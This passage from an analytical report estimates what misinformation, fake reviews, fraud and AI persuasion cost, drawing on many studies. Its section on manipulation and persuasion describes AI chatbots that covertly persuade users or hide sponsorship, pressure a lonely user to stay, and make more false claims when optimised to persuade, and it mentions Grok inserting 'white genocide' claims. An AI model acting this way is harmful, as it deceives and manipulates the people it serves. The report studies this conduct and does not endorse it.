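Gandhi and colleagues also separate the harm caused by the fakes from the harm caused by knowing that fakes exist. The table gives their December 2024 results when prices can adjust, compared with a shop that has neither fakes nor suspicion.

| Situation | Shoppers' welfare | Amazon's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews that shoppers believe | −0.79% | +0.69% |
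| No fake reviews, but shoppers still suspect them | +0.15% | −1.74% |
| Fake reviews, and shoppers suspect them | −0.68% | −0.96% |

Suspicion alone makes shoppers slightly better off because it pushes down the prices of good products. A seller can charge extra for a kettle rated 4.8 stars only if people believe the rating. If they half believe it, the good kettle has to compete on price with a mediocre one. The benefit may not last, because the model assumes the same products stay on sale, while in practice a maker who earns less from a better kettle has less reason to make one. Mistrust of news doesn't bring this benefit, since most online news is already free.

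The revenue figures in the table show why Amazon has little reason to act alone. According to the draft's text, Amazon would lose slightly if fakes and suspicion both vanished, but the table shows a gain of about 1 per cent, and the 2025 version likewise concludes that fake reviews "ultimately harm the platform". Amazon can delete fakes, but it would find it much harder to persuade shoppers to trust ratings again. If it deletes the fakes quietly and shoppers go on suspecting them, it loses a further 0.8 per cent of its revenue, while shoppers do better than in any other case. According to UCLA Anderson Review, a platform would earn the most by convincing the public that it polices fakes hard while blocking only enough of them to be believed.

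### From rumour to hospital

A shopper sees a rating and buys within minutes, so researchers can observe nearly the whole sequence. A health rumour does its damage through a longer chain. Someone has to see it, believe it, act on it and lose something as a result:

loss = people exposed × share who come to believe it × share of believers who act on it × loss per act

Suppose a rumour reaches 10 million people, 2 per cent of them come to believe it, one believer in ten acts on it, and each act costs $500. The loss is $10 million. Now suppose that each of the four numbers could be half or twice the true value. If all four err in the same direction, the true loss could be as low as $0.6 million or as high as $160 million. Independent errors usually cancel to some extent, and their combined size is

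combined factor = exp √(ln²k₁ + ln²k₂ + ln²k₃ + ln²k₄)

where each k is the factor by which one link might be wrong. With k equal to 2 for all four, the combined factor is 4, which gives a range from $2.5 million to $40 million.

Many of the people most exposed to vaccine rumours already distrusted vaccines, so the links are not independent and multiplying the averages overstates the loss.

### What vaccine refusal cost

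Estimates for COVID-19 vaccines show how much depends on the middle of the chain. The cost of hospital care is easy to estimate. *Unvaccinated COVID patients cost the U.S. health system billions of dollars* (2021), by the American health policy organisation KFF, estimated that vaccination could have prevented 690,000 hospital stays between June and November 2021, which cost $13.8 billion at $20,000 each. A later KFF analysis estimated that vaccination could have prevented 60 per cent of adult COVID-19 deaths since June 2021.

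Both figures cover people who were unvaccinated for any reason, including those who had heard no rumours and never got round to it, so the figures are upper limits on what misinformation could have caused in those months. Several groups have tried to estimate the share it did cause.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security put the harm from voluntary non-vaccination at no less than $1 billion a day, according to Epidemiology Monitor's *Hopkins Center Makes Visible The Harms And Costs Of Bad Information*. The centre assumed that misinformation and disinformation caused between 5 and 30 per cent of that harm, or $50 million to $300 million a day. It also estimated that such information had kept 2 million to 12 million people unvaccinated, which is 5 to 30 per cent of 40 million.

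The Council of Canadian Academies' *Fault Lines* (2023) estimated that misinformation contributed to the vaccine hesitancy of 2.35 million Canadians between March and November 2021. It also estimated what would have happened if people who thought the pandemic was a hoax or exaggerated had not delayed or refused vaccination. ScienceUpFirst's *The cost of misinformation* summarises the result as 13,000 fewer hospital stays, 2,800 fewer deaths and a saving of 299 million Canadian dollars. The calculation attributes these people's refusal entirely to that belief, although some of them would have found another reason to refuse.

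Higgins, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation about COVID-19 Vaccines Cost the United States $2 Billion from Hospitalizations*, simulated American vaccinations, infections, hospital stays and deaths in 2021 with and without misinformation. According to a conference summary, *Cost of Vaccine Misinformation on the US Healthcare System*, the simulation used data on how common misinformation and hesitancy were in each state and age group. They attributed 66,000 hospital stays, 45,000 deaths and $2 billion in hospital costs to misinformation. Their range for the cost, $1.79 billion to $2.33 billion, is too narrow to account for much uncertainty about whether false beliefs caused people to refuse vaccination.

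Higgins and colleagues' estimate of deaths looks too high relative to their estimate of hospital stays. They estimate 68 deaths for every 100 stays, compared with 22 in the Canadian estimate. But if even a tenth of their estimated deaths are real, the $2 billion in the paper's title is a small part of the loss. The US Department of Transportation values each prevented death at $13.7 million, which puts the loss at about $62 billion for 4,500 deaths and $617 billion for the full 45,000.

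A simulation can also produce a very large total by assuming the maximum effect at one step. Public Health Post's *When Lies Go Viral, So Does Disease* describes a COVID-19 model in which a single exposure to an unreliable source is enough to misinform someone. In that model, 47 million more Americans catch the virus than in a population that resists misinformation, at a cost of more than $143 billion in health care. This is the model's worst case, and the cost depends heavily on that assumption about exposure.

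### How many refusals came from false beliefs

A Japanese survey allows a rough check on the share. *Vaccine-related misinformation and attitude toward COVID-19 vaccination in Japan* reports how 28,175 people responded to seven false claims about the vaccines, at a time when the vaccines were easy to get. Of those unwilling to be vaccinated, 36.6 per cent endorsed at least one claim, compared with 8.1 per cent of the vaccinated.

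Out of every 100 refusers, about 63 accepted none of the claims and 37 accepted at least one. Among vaccinated people, there were only about 6 who accepted a claim for every 63 who accepted none. These claims could therefore explain at most 31 of every 100 refusals, and only if the belief caused the refusal every time. Some people probably decided against the vaccine first and picked up the claim afterwards, which would lower the share. Other false claims, which the survey didn't ask about, would raise it. The survey covered Japan rather than the United States, but the upper end of the Johns Hopkins range looks about as high as such a share could reasonably go.

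People who believe a false claim do not always act on it. KFF (2026) polled 2,480 American adults on four vaccine myths, including the claim that researchers have proved that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism. Of parents who had skipped or delayed a recommended childhood vaccine, 57 per cent thought this claim was definitely or probably true, but so did 30 per cent of parents whose children were up to date with their vaccines.

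### False stories and true ones

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand measured both exposure and persuasion in a 2024 paper in *Science*, summarised by Disabled World. They used survey experiments and AI to estimate how more than 13,000 Facebook posts about COVID-19 vaccines affected people's willingness to be vaccinated. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation reduced willingness more per view, but few people saw them. Unflagged posts that were accurate but had a sceptical slant, such as reports of a rare death after vaccination, had 46 times the total effect. The researchers estimate that these unflagged posts lowered vaccination intentions by 2.3 percentage points, or about 3 million people. Dividing by 46 gives about 65,000 people for the flagged posts.

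This method still measures only intentions, and some people who say they won't be vaccinated change their minds. *Effects of Antivaccine Tweets on COVID-19 Vaccinations, Cases, and Deaths* (2024) notes that earlier work extrapolated from headline experiments to views on Facebook. The paper instead links the anti-vaccine tweets that people in each American county saw to actual vaccinations and cases there. However, counties where people saw more of these tweets may differ in other ways that also affect vaccination.

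The difference between 65,000 and 3 million comes mostly from how misinformation is defined. Someone who reads a newspaper story about one death after vaccination, and never learns how rare such deaths are, may refuse a vaccine that she would have taken with the full facts. By the informed-choice benchmark, she has suffered the same harm as someone who believed a lie. But the newspaper printed nothing false, and few people would want a government to penalise it.

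### Are the harms overstated?

Sceptics of the alarm over misinformation have figures like the 65,000 in mind. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* that average exposure to false and inflammatory content is low and that most of it goes to a narrow fringe already motivated to seek it out. Research on Twitter during the 2016 American election found that 1 per cent of users accounted for 80 per cent of exposure to fake news sources. If those users already agreed with what they read, it changed few decisions. Drew Altman, the head of KFF, writes in *Americans May Be Smarter About Vaccines Than You Think* (2026) that "only a sliver of the public" are hard-core refusers who believe the lies. In KFF's poll, fewer than one adult in ten firmly believed any one of the four myths.

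This is a strong objection to totals that apply an experiment's result to a whole country. *A Comparative Case Study Analysis* cites a study in which exposure to misinformation cut the intention to be vaccinated by 6.4 percentage points. If the same drop applied to all 258 million American adults, 16.5 million fewer people would intend to be vaccinated. That is more than five times the number Allen and colleagues estimated from what Facebook users saw.

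Others read the same evidence as a sign of serious harm. Stephan Lewandowsky, a cognitive psychologist quoted by Medical Xpress (2023), said the Canadian report "demonstrates and quantifies the pervasive potential" of misinformation. The report is better at showing that potential than at measuring the harm, because it does not test whether the beliefs caused the refusals.

Counting visits to unreliable sites misses claims that reach people in other ways. Two-thirds of American adults have heard that the MMR vaccine causes autism, and 46 per cent have heard that COVID-19 vaccines killed more people than the virus. Altman accepts that a lie occasionally spreads widely when someone influential repeats it, and gives the example of the "death panels" that 41 per cent of Americans believed were in the Affordable Care Act. Many people are also unsure what to believe, and at least half of adults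 answered "probably true" or "probably false" for each of KFF's myths.

A small fringe can also do a lot of damage when the harm is contagious. Public health officials usually aim to vaccinate about 95 per cent of a community against measles. If rumours cut a town's vaccination rate from 96 to 93 per cent, measles can spread there, even though the average American's opinion has barely changed. Some of the harm then falls on babies too young for the vaccine, which makes it an externality in the strict sense. Budak and colleagues don't deny this, and they want platforms held accountable for exposure at the extremes, where it is heaviest. The two sides therefore disagree more about the average person than about where the danger is greatest.

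### Votes

Political decisions are harder to price. In a 2017 study of the 2016 US presidential election, Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow estimated that the average American adult saw and remembered about one fake story, or perhaps several. One television campaign advertisement shifts vote shares by about 0.02 percentage points. If a fake story is as persuasive as an advertisement, fake news changed vote shares by hundredths of a percentage point, much less than the winning margin in the states that decided the election. That equal persuasiveness is an assumption, like the 5 to 30 per cent for vaccines, and a story that voters mistake for news could persuade them more.

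Even perfect data on how misinformation persuades voters would not be enough to price the harm it does through elections. Someone who buys a bad kettle because of a fake review bears the loss personally, but someone who votes on a false belief almost never decides the election, so nearly all of the cost of a worse government falls on other people. To price that cost, an economist would have to estimate how much worse the elected government was than the alternative, and about half the voters would dispute that it was worse at all.

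### What AI has added

All the COVID-19 estimates above concern 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released, so AI added practically nothing to those losses. Whether it has added to later losses depends on whether it has strengthened any link in the chain from false information to harm, and there is little evidence on this so far.

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown because false stories were already plentiful and demand limits how many people read them. By this argument, someone who spends an hour a day on vaccine rumours will still spend an hour if AI triples the number of rumours.

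Writing is a small part of what a fake review costs a seller. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that buying one costs roughly as much as making the product plus a quarter of its price, because the seller has to refund the purchase and pay taxes and fees. For a $25 kettle that costs $10 to make, that is about $16.25, and a language model could save almost none of it. Better prose wouldn't help sellers much either. In Akesson and colleagues' study, sloppy fakes misled shoppers about as well as polished ones, and inflated star ratings alone did about half the damage. AI might matter more on sites that accept reviews without a purchase.

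The clearest sign that AI affects shoppers comes from Amazon's AI-written summaries of product reviews. *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* finds that the summaries give fake reviews too much weight, because fake reviews tend to mention more of the common themes that the summaries draw on. After Amazon introduced the summaries, products that it sells itself, whose reviews are harder to manipulate, fell by around 10 per cent in the sales rankings compared with other products. Products likelier to have fake reviews rose by around 20 per cent. The researchers had to guess from indirect signs which products had fake reviews, and changes in sales rank don't show how much money shoppers lost. But AI would still have added to the harm from fake reviews that people had already written, because it increased shoppers' exposure to them.

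KFF's poll finds no general rise in Americans' exposure to the four health myths it covers. The shares who have heard each one have been fairly steady for several years, and the share who have heard that mRNA vaccines can change a person's DNA fell from 45 to 36 per cent between April 2025 and mid-2026. More people now call the DNA myth definitely false, but the share who say the same of the claim that the COVID-19 vaccines killed more people than the virus has fallen from 47 per cent in June 2023 to 39 per cent. Because the four myths are old, the poll would miss any new ones that AI has helped to spread.

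In the same poll, 35 per cent of adults who ask AI tools for health advice at least weekly think it definitely or probably true that the MMR vaccine causes autism, compared with 20 per cent of those who never do. The link holds after KFF allows for age, race, education and party, but it does not prove that AI tools cause the belief. The gap is larger for social media, at 37 per cent against 16. People without a doctor they trust are also more likely to believe vaccine myths, and they may be turning to chatbots because they have nobody else to ask.

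A randomised trial could separate these explanations. Researchers could offer a chatbot to half of a group of parents with questions about vaccines, leave the other half to their usual sources, and check the children's vaccination records a year later. The trial would also include parents who asked an honest question and were not looking for a rumour, a group the argument about demand leaves out. The chatbot could increase or reduce harm, since it might talk a worried parent out of a myth.

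## Manipulation and persuasion

A chatbot can persuade a worried parent to reject a vaccine myth or to believe it. If it persuades her with false information, an economist can use the informed-choice benchmark to price the damage by asking what she would have done had she known the truth. Manipulation is harder to price because it can change what people want as well as what they believe. Someone may know every relevant fact about a product and be content with buying it, yet want it only because a seller spent weeks encouraging them to. If an economist asks whether they regret the purchase, they will say no, and the measured loss will be zero.

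### What makes influence manipulative

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reviews several definitions of manipulation. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily notice. Robert Noggle's early work treats it as trickery, meaning an attempt to give someone a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or a fixation on the wrong detail. Other writers describe it as pressure that stops short of force, as when a doctor makes clear that refusing a drug will upset them. Michael Klenk defines it by the manipulator's attitude, which is not caring whether the method used shows the target any real reason to agree.

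A man believes that NASA staged the Moon landings, and a chatbot spends ten minutes showing him evidence that they were real. If he knows what the chatbot is for and the evidence is sound, this is ordinary persuasion on all of these accounts. It becomes hidden influence if he thinks he is using a neutral assistant and its operator has secretly told it to argue. If the developers trained the chatbot to give whatever reply shifts beliefs most, true or not, it is manipulative on Klenk's account even though its conclusion is correct.

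Another chatbot poses as an impartial adviser but secretly earns a commission on loans. A woman borrows $2,000 through it and repays $90 a month for three years, when her own bank would have charged $65. Every figure the chatbot gave her was true, but it talked mainly about how soon the money would arrive. This is hidden influence because the commission was secret, and trickery because the chatbot drew her attention away from the price, though it put no pressure on her. She overpays by $900, most of which is a transfer to the lender and the chatbot's owner. She may stay happy with the loan for years, but an economist could still find the loss by telling her the bank's rate.

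A companion chatbot is a harder case. When a lonely man says goodnight, it tells him how wonderful he is and how much it will miss him, and asks him to stay a little longer. This is pressure rather than covert influence, because the chatbot hides nothing, and it is also trickery if the guilt he feels is out of place. But he enjoys the company, and after six months he no longer much wants to ring his sister in the evenings, as he used to. He has lost something he valued if we judge by his preferences six months ago, but nothing if we judge by his current ones.

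Showing that an influence is manipulative doesn't show that it has a cost. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen considers calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means to be manipulation, but thinks much manipulation of this kind is harmless. Many people also think manipulation can wrong someone even when it benefits them, and a price based only on harm leaves out that objection.

### How far a conversation moves people

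In most experiments on AI persuasion, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chat with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rate the statement again. The effect is the difference between this group and a control group that has no persuasive conversation.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 models could persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. The average effect was 9.4 points. A conversation moved people 41 to 52 per cent more than a 200-word message by the same model. The most persuasive instruction was to supply facts and evidence. Some techniques that human campaigners use, such as moral reframing, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

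Giving the model information about the person made it only 0.43 points more persuasive. This seems to conflict with an earlier experiment by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, in which 900 people debated either a human or the model. When one side was more persuasive than the other, GPT-4 was the more persuasive side 64 per cent of the time if it had been given its opponent's age, politics and other details. But Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of personalising arguments on a far larger sample, and none added more than 1 point.

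The most persuasive models were also less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model set up for maximum persuasion would shift people's views by 15.9 points and make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate (six or seven false claims). The average model made about six claims, 16 per cent of them inaccurate (about one false claim). Telling a model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive, so the falsehoods are probably a by-product of making so many claims.

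*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, compares AI with skilled human debaters across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and could win £1,000.

| Human persuaders | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
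| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 4.1 |
| Coached debaters against an AI slowed to human speed | 0.0 |

The AI's lead came from writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether the people being persuaded felt that their partner had lied.

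Moving a slider to report a changed opinion takes little effort, so it matters whether people also act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models urged British adults to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. In the larger of two experiments, this raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, so it is hard to say that the models led them to make worse choices.

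### From survey points to votes

A 9-point shift in a survey experiment does not equal a 9-point swing in an election, because the researchers paid participants to focus, usually questioned them minutes later and showed them no opposing arguments.

Most of AI's persuasive effect fades. In the 2025 study of 707 issues, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month. In the contest with human experts, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect disappeared. The AI also raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for canvassers, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

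The largest obstacle to persuasion by chatbot may be getting the conversation to happen. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into chats about subjects such as baseball, and users noticed at once. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a less obvious version in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 registered American voters to use it, starting with four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever a conversation gave it a natural opening. The other users had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

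Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a $1,500 monthly payment, the covert persuasion would have shifted about 1 voter in 100 and the open conversation about 21. The margin of error for the covert effect includes zero.

Four in ten users in the stealth group never saw an argument about basic income, even after the researchers added features to steer the conversation towards the economy. This only partly explains the weak effect, because users who did see the argument shifted their views by about 0.07 standard deviations. The typical mention was 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Stealth users were also more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this would bear part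 of the cost itself by losing customers. The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because its effect had no time to fade. The researchers also kept the stealth instructions deliberately mild, so a determined company might persuade users more effectively, but it would also be easier to catch.

These losses combine roughly as follows:

change in vote share = share of voters reached × immediate effect × share of effect that lasts − the same for the other side

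If a campaign got 2 per cent of voters into a conversation that shifted their agreement by 13 points, and 15 per cent of the effect lasted until polling day, it would gain about 0.04 points of vote share, or 400 votes in a million. This generously assumes that a point of agreement is worth a point of vote share. If the conversations took place the day before the vote and none of the effect faded, the gain would be about 2,600 votes in a million. Either gain could decide a very close race.

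Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that chatbots and campaign videos were about equally persuasive, with an effect of 13 points immediately and 5 points five weeks later. They recruited people through Meta advertisements and a survey site, and from this estimated that a campaign would pay $48 to $74 per persuaded voter for chatbots, compared with $100 for video advertising.

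That comparison heavily favours the chatbots, because Chen and colleagues assumed that chatbots keep all of their survey effect in the real world and advertisements keep only 1 per cent. The 12 experts they asked about advertisements gave a median estimate of 14 per cent. If both kept 14 per cent, video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter and chatbots about $340 to $530. That figure may be too low for chatbots, since a person who chooses to talk to one may pay more attention than someone waiting for a YouTube video to start, but the claim that chatbots are cheaper depends on assuming that they keep far more of their effect than advertisements do. Chatbots are also hard to scale. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing their Meta advertisement to 130 million Americans would yield 57,000 votes.

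### Beliefs that AI corrects

Some persuasion leaves people better informed, and an estimate of the net cost has to subtract that benefit. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. In an early trial by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), participants' belief in their chosen theory fell by about a fifth and had not recovered two months later.

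The reasons for discounting the harm of AI manipulation also apply to the benefit of AI debunking. The trials paid believers to discuss their theory, which few would do unprompted. If the stealth experiment is evidence that AI manipulation is a minor problem, AI debunking should also have modest effects in everyday use. The value of correcting a belief also depends on whether people then act differently. A man who gives up his theory about the Moon landings will probably make the same decisions as before, so the gain is close to zero, but a parent who gives up a vaccine myth may protect her own child and other people's.

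Hackenburg and colleagues, in their study of expert persuaders, add that AI should be compared with whatever it replaces. A chatbot that gets a fifth of its facts wrong could still improve on a misleading leaflet, but it could equally replace an accurate newspaper.

### Buyers who are content

Shopping offers a cleaner test because researchers can see what people choose and ask them to reconsider. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent ebook readers pick a Kindle book using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. They then let participants keep the book or swap it for $1, and offered the same choice again after revealing which books were sponsored.

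| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting them | Change in share keeping the book after the reveal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral wording | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 |
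| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 |

Persuasion nearly tripled how often participants chose sponsored books, and the labels barely reduced this. Yet the buyers seemed content, since about a third of participants preferred their book to the dollar regardless of how they had shopped, and most of those still did after learning about the steering.

Economists call a cost that people impose on themselves by mistake, and so leave out of their decisions, an *internality*:

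internality = what the person was willing to pay − what the purchase is worth to them without the mistake

That last value is hard to find. *Behavioural welfare economics*, the branch of economics that deals with unreliable choices, has three main ways of looking for it.

Researchers can correct the mistake and let people choose again, as Salvi and colleagues did. Of every 100 people whom the chatbot persuaded, about 35 kept the book at first and 30 after the reveal. If each of the five who changed their minds had overvalued the book by $1, the internality would average 5 cents a shopper. This could be too high, because people who had seen the labels all along gave up their books at the same rate, which suggests that people were annoyed by the experiment's sales tactics rather than influenced by new information. It could also be too low for a real shop. The researchers chose the sponsored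 books at random, so they were no worse or more expensive than the rest, whereas a real sponsor may be paying to sell something overpriced. Researchers also can't tell from a single $1 offer whether someone values a book at 90 cents or nothing.

Researchers can also compare ordinary buyers with experts. Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015) found that pharmacists bought brand-name headache pills over chemically identical store brands 9 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the average shopper. For the loan chatbot, researchers could look at which loans bank staff take out themselves. Experts are a poor guide where tastes legitimately differ, and some choices, such as how a lonely man should spend his evenings, have no experts.

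Bernheim and Rangel (2009) proposed a third approach, which avoids deciding what people truly want. The economist discards only choices that there is a specific reason to distrust, such as those made by someone confused about the options, and uses the rest. If the remaining choices conflict, the estimate is a range. Suppose that in the morning the lonely man would pay $10 a month for an app that cuts the chatbot off at ten o'clock, but in the evening, with the chatbot pleading, he would pay nothing. An economist who rejects the evening choice as the product of pressure puts the harm at $10 a month. One who sees no grounds for rejecting either choice puts it between $0 and $10.

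None of these methods puts a separate price on lost autonomy. Some readers gave up a book they had liked, even though the warning and labels had already disclosed the steering. They may have been paying up to a dollar to reject that steering. An economist could count this as a real preference, but the experiment cannot separate it from second thoughts about the book.

### Arguments that cancel out

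Persuasion can also waste resources without changing anyone's choice, when two sides push in opposite directions. The economist Gordon Tullock's model of contests shows how. Two campaigns compete for a prize worth V to the winner, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the messages. If a message costs c, a campaign that sends x messages against a rival's y can expect

V × x ÷ (x + y) − c × x

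When both campaigns make their best reply to the other, each sends V ÷ 4c messages, where V is the value of the prize and c is the cost of a message, and so spends a quarter of the prize. With a prize of $1 million and a cost of $1 a message, each sends 250,000 messages, spends $250,000 and wins half the time. If AI cuts the cost to 10 cents, each sends 2.5 million messages but still spends $250,000 and wins half the time. If every message takes its recipient ten seconds, worth 5 cents at $18 an hour, the value of the public's lost time rises from $25,000 to $250,000.

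The model treats the messages as noise. If some of them inform voters, the extra messages have a benefit, at least while people keep reading. The messages also cancel out only if both sides have equally good tools. Hackenburg and colleagues, writing about expert persuaders, worry that influence could go to whoever can afford the best models, or to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. They also note that cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with richer rivals.

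### The price of a fake crowd

Some campaigns buy fake engagement to give the appearance of support. NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga, regularly pays for fake likes and comments to see whether social networks remove them. In the 2025 round, described in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), sellers delivered about 99,000 fake comments, likes, shares and views to 126 non-political posts. The main text gives the cost as €252, or a quarter of a cent each, but the summary gives the same figure for a separate test of advertisements. The researchers' ten cryptocurrency payments to sellers totalled about $230, so the cost is at least the right order of magnitude.

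On X, €10 bought 156,000 views. The same number of ad views would cost about $1,000 at $6.55 per thousand, the bottom of the range in the ANA's advertising benchmark. Platforms removed half of the fake accounts within five weeks, up from 13 per cent in 2024, but 84 per cent of the fake engagement on Instagram was still there after four weeks. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues treat the price of a fake account as a sign of how strongly a platform resists manipulation. An account cost less than one cent on Instagram, which removed 22 per cent of them, and 71.5 cents on the Russian network VKontakte, which removed 96 per cent. X doesn't fit this pattern, because it removed 82 per cent but its accounts cost only 1.3 cents.

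These prices don't measure harm. A €10 sale shows that the buyer expected to gain at least €10 and that the seller could supply the views for less. If only bots see the post, hardly anyone else loses anything. But much of the content these bots promote advertises cryptocurrency scams. If the inflated count leads the platform's software to show such a post to real people, the loss could be thousands of times the price.

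### Fraud

Fraud is the form of manipulation with the best records, because victims can say how much money they lost. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, received reports of $15.9 billion in losses in 2025, up from $12.5 billion in 2024. Impostors, who pretend to be a bank or a relative, for example, accounted for $3.5 billion of the 2025 losses. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $20.877 billion in losses from more than a million complaints. The two totals overlap, so adding them would count some losses twice. The FTC's database includes reports from other government agencies, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

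Most fraud victims never report their losses. The FTC has estimated that the true loss in 2024 "could be as high as" $195.9 billion. *Five Fraud Stats From 2025*, a page for consumers, presents this upper figure as an estimate that Americans lost $196 billion, and adds that only 2 to 6.7 per cent of victims report. Dividing reported losses by that percentage would overstate the total if people who lose more are more likely to report. Suppose ten people lose $50 each, one loses $10,000, and only the last reports it. One victim in eleven has reported, but that report covers 95 per cent of the money. Multiplying the reported loss by eleven gives $110,000, but the real total is $10,500.

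The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) multiplies the FBI's total by about seven to reach $148.2 billion. A multiplier of three would give $63 billion from the same complaints, so an estimate of this kind reflects the assumed reporting rate more than the crimes themselves.

Whatever the total, the stolen money is a transfer, as in the cloned-voice scam. Only the other losses, such as the criminals' effort, are social costs, regardless of who repays the victims. If anyone can take up scamming, the stolen sum can arguably serve as a rough estimate of the value of that effort, because people will keep joining until the takings barely cover their time and equipment. This reasoning fails where a few gangs keep newcomers out, so that their takings exceed the value of what they put in.

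In 2025 the FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time, recording 22,364 complaints with losses of $893 million, or 4.3 per cent of total losses. SecureWorld (2026) calls this "a floor, not a ceiling". That is probably true of the number of scams that used AI, because victims may not realise that the voice on the phone was synthetic. Applying the Consumer Federation's multiplier to the reported losses gives $6.3 billion.

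The losses caused by AI could be lower than the $893 million reported, since some of these victims would have lost their money to a human caller. The average AI-related complaint involved about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints, but this may reflect the type of scam more than the use of AI. Investment scams, which tend to take large sums with or without AI, account for $632 million of the AI-related losses, or about 71 per cent, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, and for only 41 per cent of losses overall. A fairer test would compare losses among investment scams alone, with investigators using recordings and messages to establish which scammers had used AI, instead of relying on what victims happened to mention.

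## Damage to shared trust and knowledge

The neighbours of the man in the cloned-voice scam lost their trust in unknown callers, so even an honest bank would find them harder to reach. This kind of trust is a *commons*, a resource that many people use and nobody owns, like a shared pasture. A herder who adds a cow keeps all the milk, but everyone's animals have a little less to eat. Similarly, a fake photograph costs almost nothing to make and whoever posts it keeps all the money it earns, but it makes every genuine photograph slightly harder to believe. Viewers usually can't spot a fake at a glance, so they judge each photograph partly by how many fakes they expect to see.

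### Trust, check or ignore

Drivers in a town post photographs of flooded roads on a local forum. (The town and its figures are invented.) A genuine photograph saves another driver $2 by sending her round the flood, and a fake costs her $3 by sending her on a pointless detour. She can trust every photograph, check each one for 50 cents, or ignore them all. If a share f of the photographs are fake, her loss compared with a driver who knows which are genuine is

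loss per photograph = the smallest of f × $3 (trust), 50 cents (check) and (1 − f) × $2 (ignore)

When 10 per cent of the photographs are fake, trusting them costs her an average of 30 cents each, so she trusts them. At 30 per cent, trusting would cost 90 cents each, so she checks. However many fakes people post, she never loses more than the price of a check. AI can therefore do damage by making fakes harder to check as well as more common. If a check costs $5 and half the photographs are fake, she ignores them all and loses an average of $1 on each.

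Drivers who believe fake photographs suffer the kind of loss that the informed-choice benchmark already prices. Drivers who doubt genuine photographs lose something too. Once nobody looks at the forum, the people who took pictures in the rain have no reason to continue, so the town also loses information that no fake contradicted.

### A quiz at the Süddeutsche Zeitung

The best evidence on how people react when they discover that they can't spot fakes comes from an experiment on 17,199 readers of the Süddeutsche Zeitung (SZ), Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment, which ran in February and March 2025. Nearly all the readers were subscribers. A random half tried to identify the AI-made pictures in three pairs, while the other half guessed which countries similar pictures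 showed. The AI group got 28 per cent of the answers right, and the geography group got 88 per cent.

The AI quiz raised readers' concern about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations. In their 2025 working paper, Campante and colleagues reported that trust in news fell by 0.1 standard deviations. According to the tables in their July 2026 slides, this matches the fall in an index of trust in six outlets and platforms, from public television to TikTok. Trust in SZ fell by about 0.06 standard deviations, from 2.91 to 2.89 on a scale with a maximum of 3.

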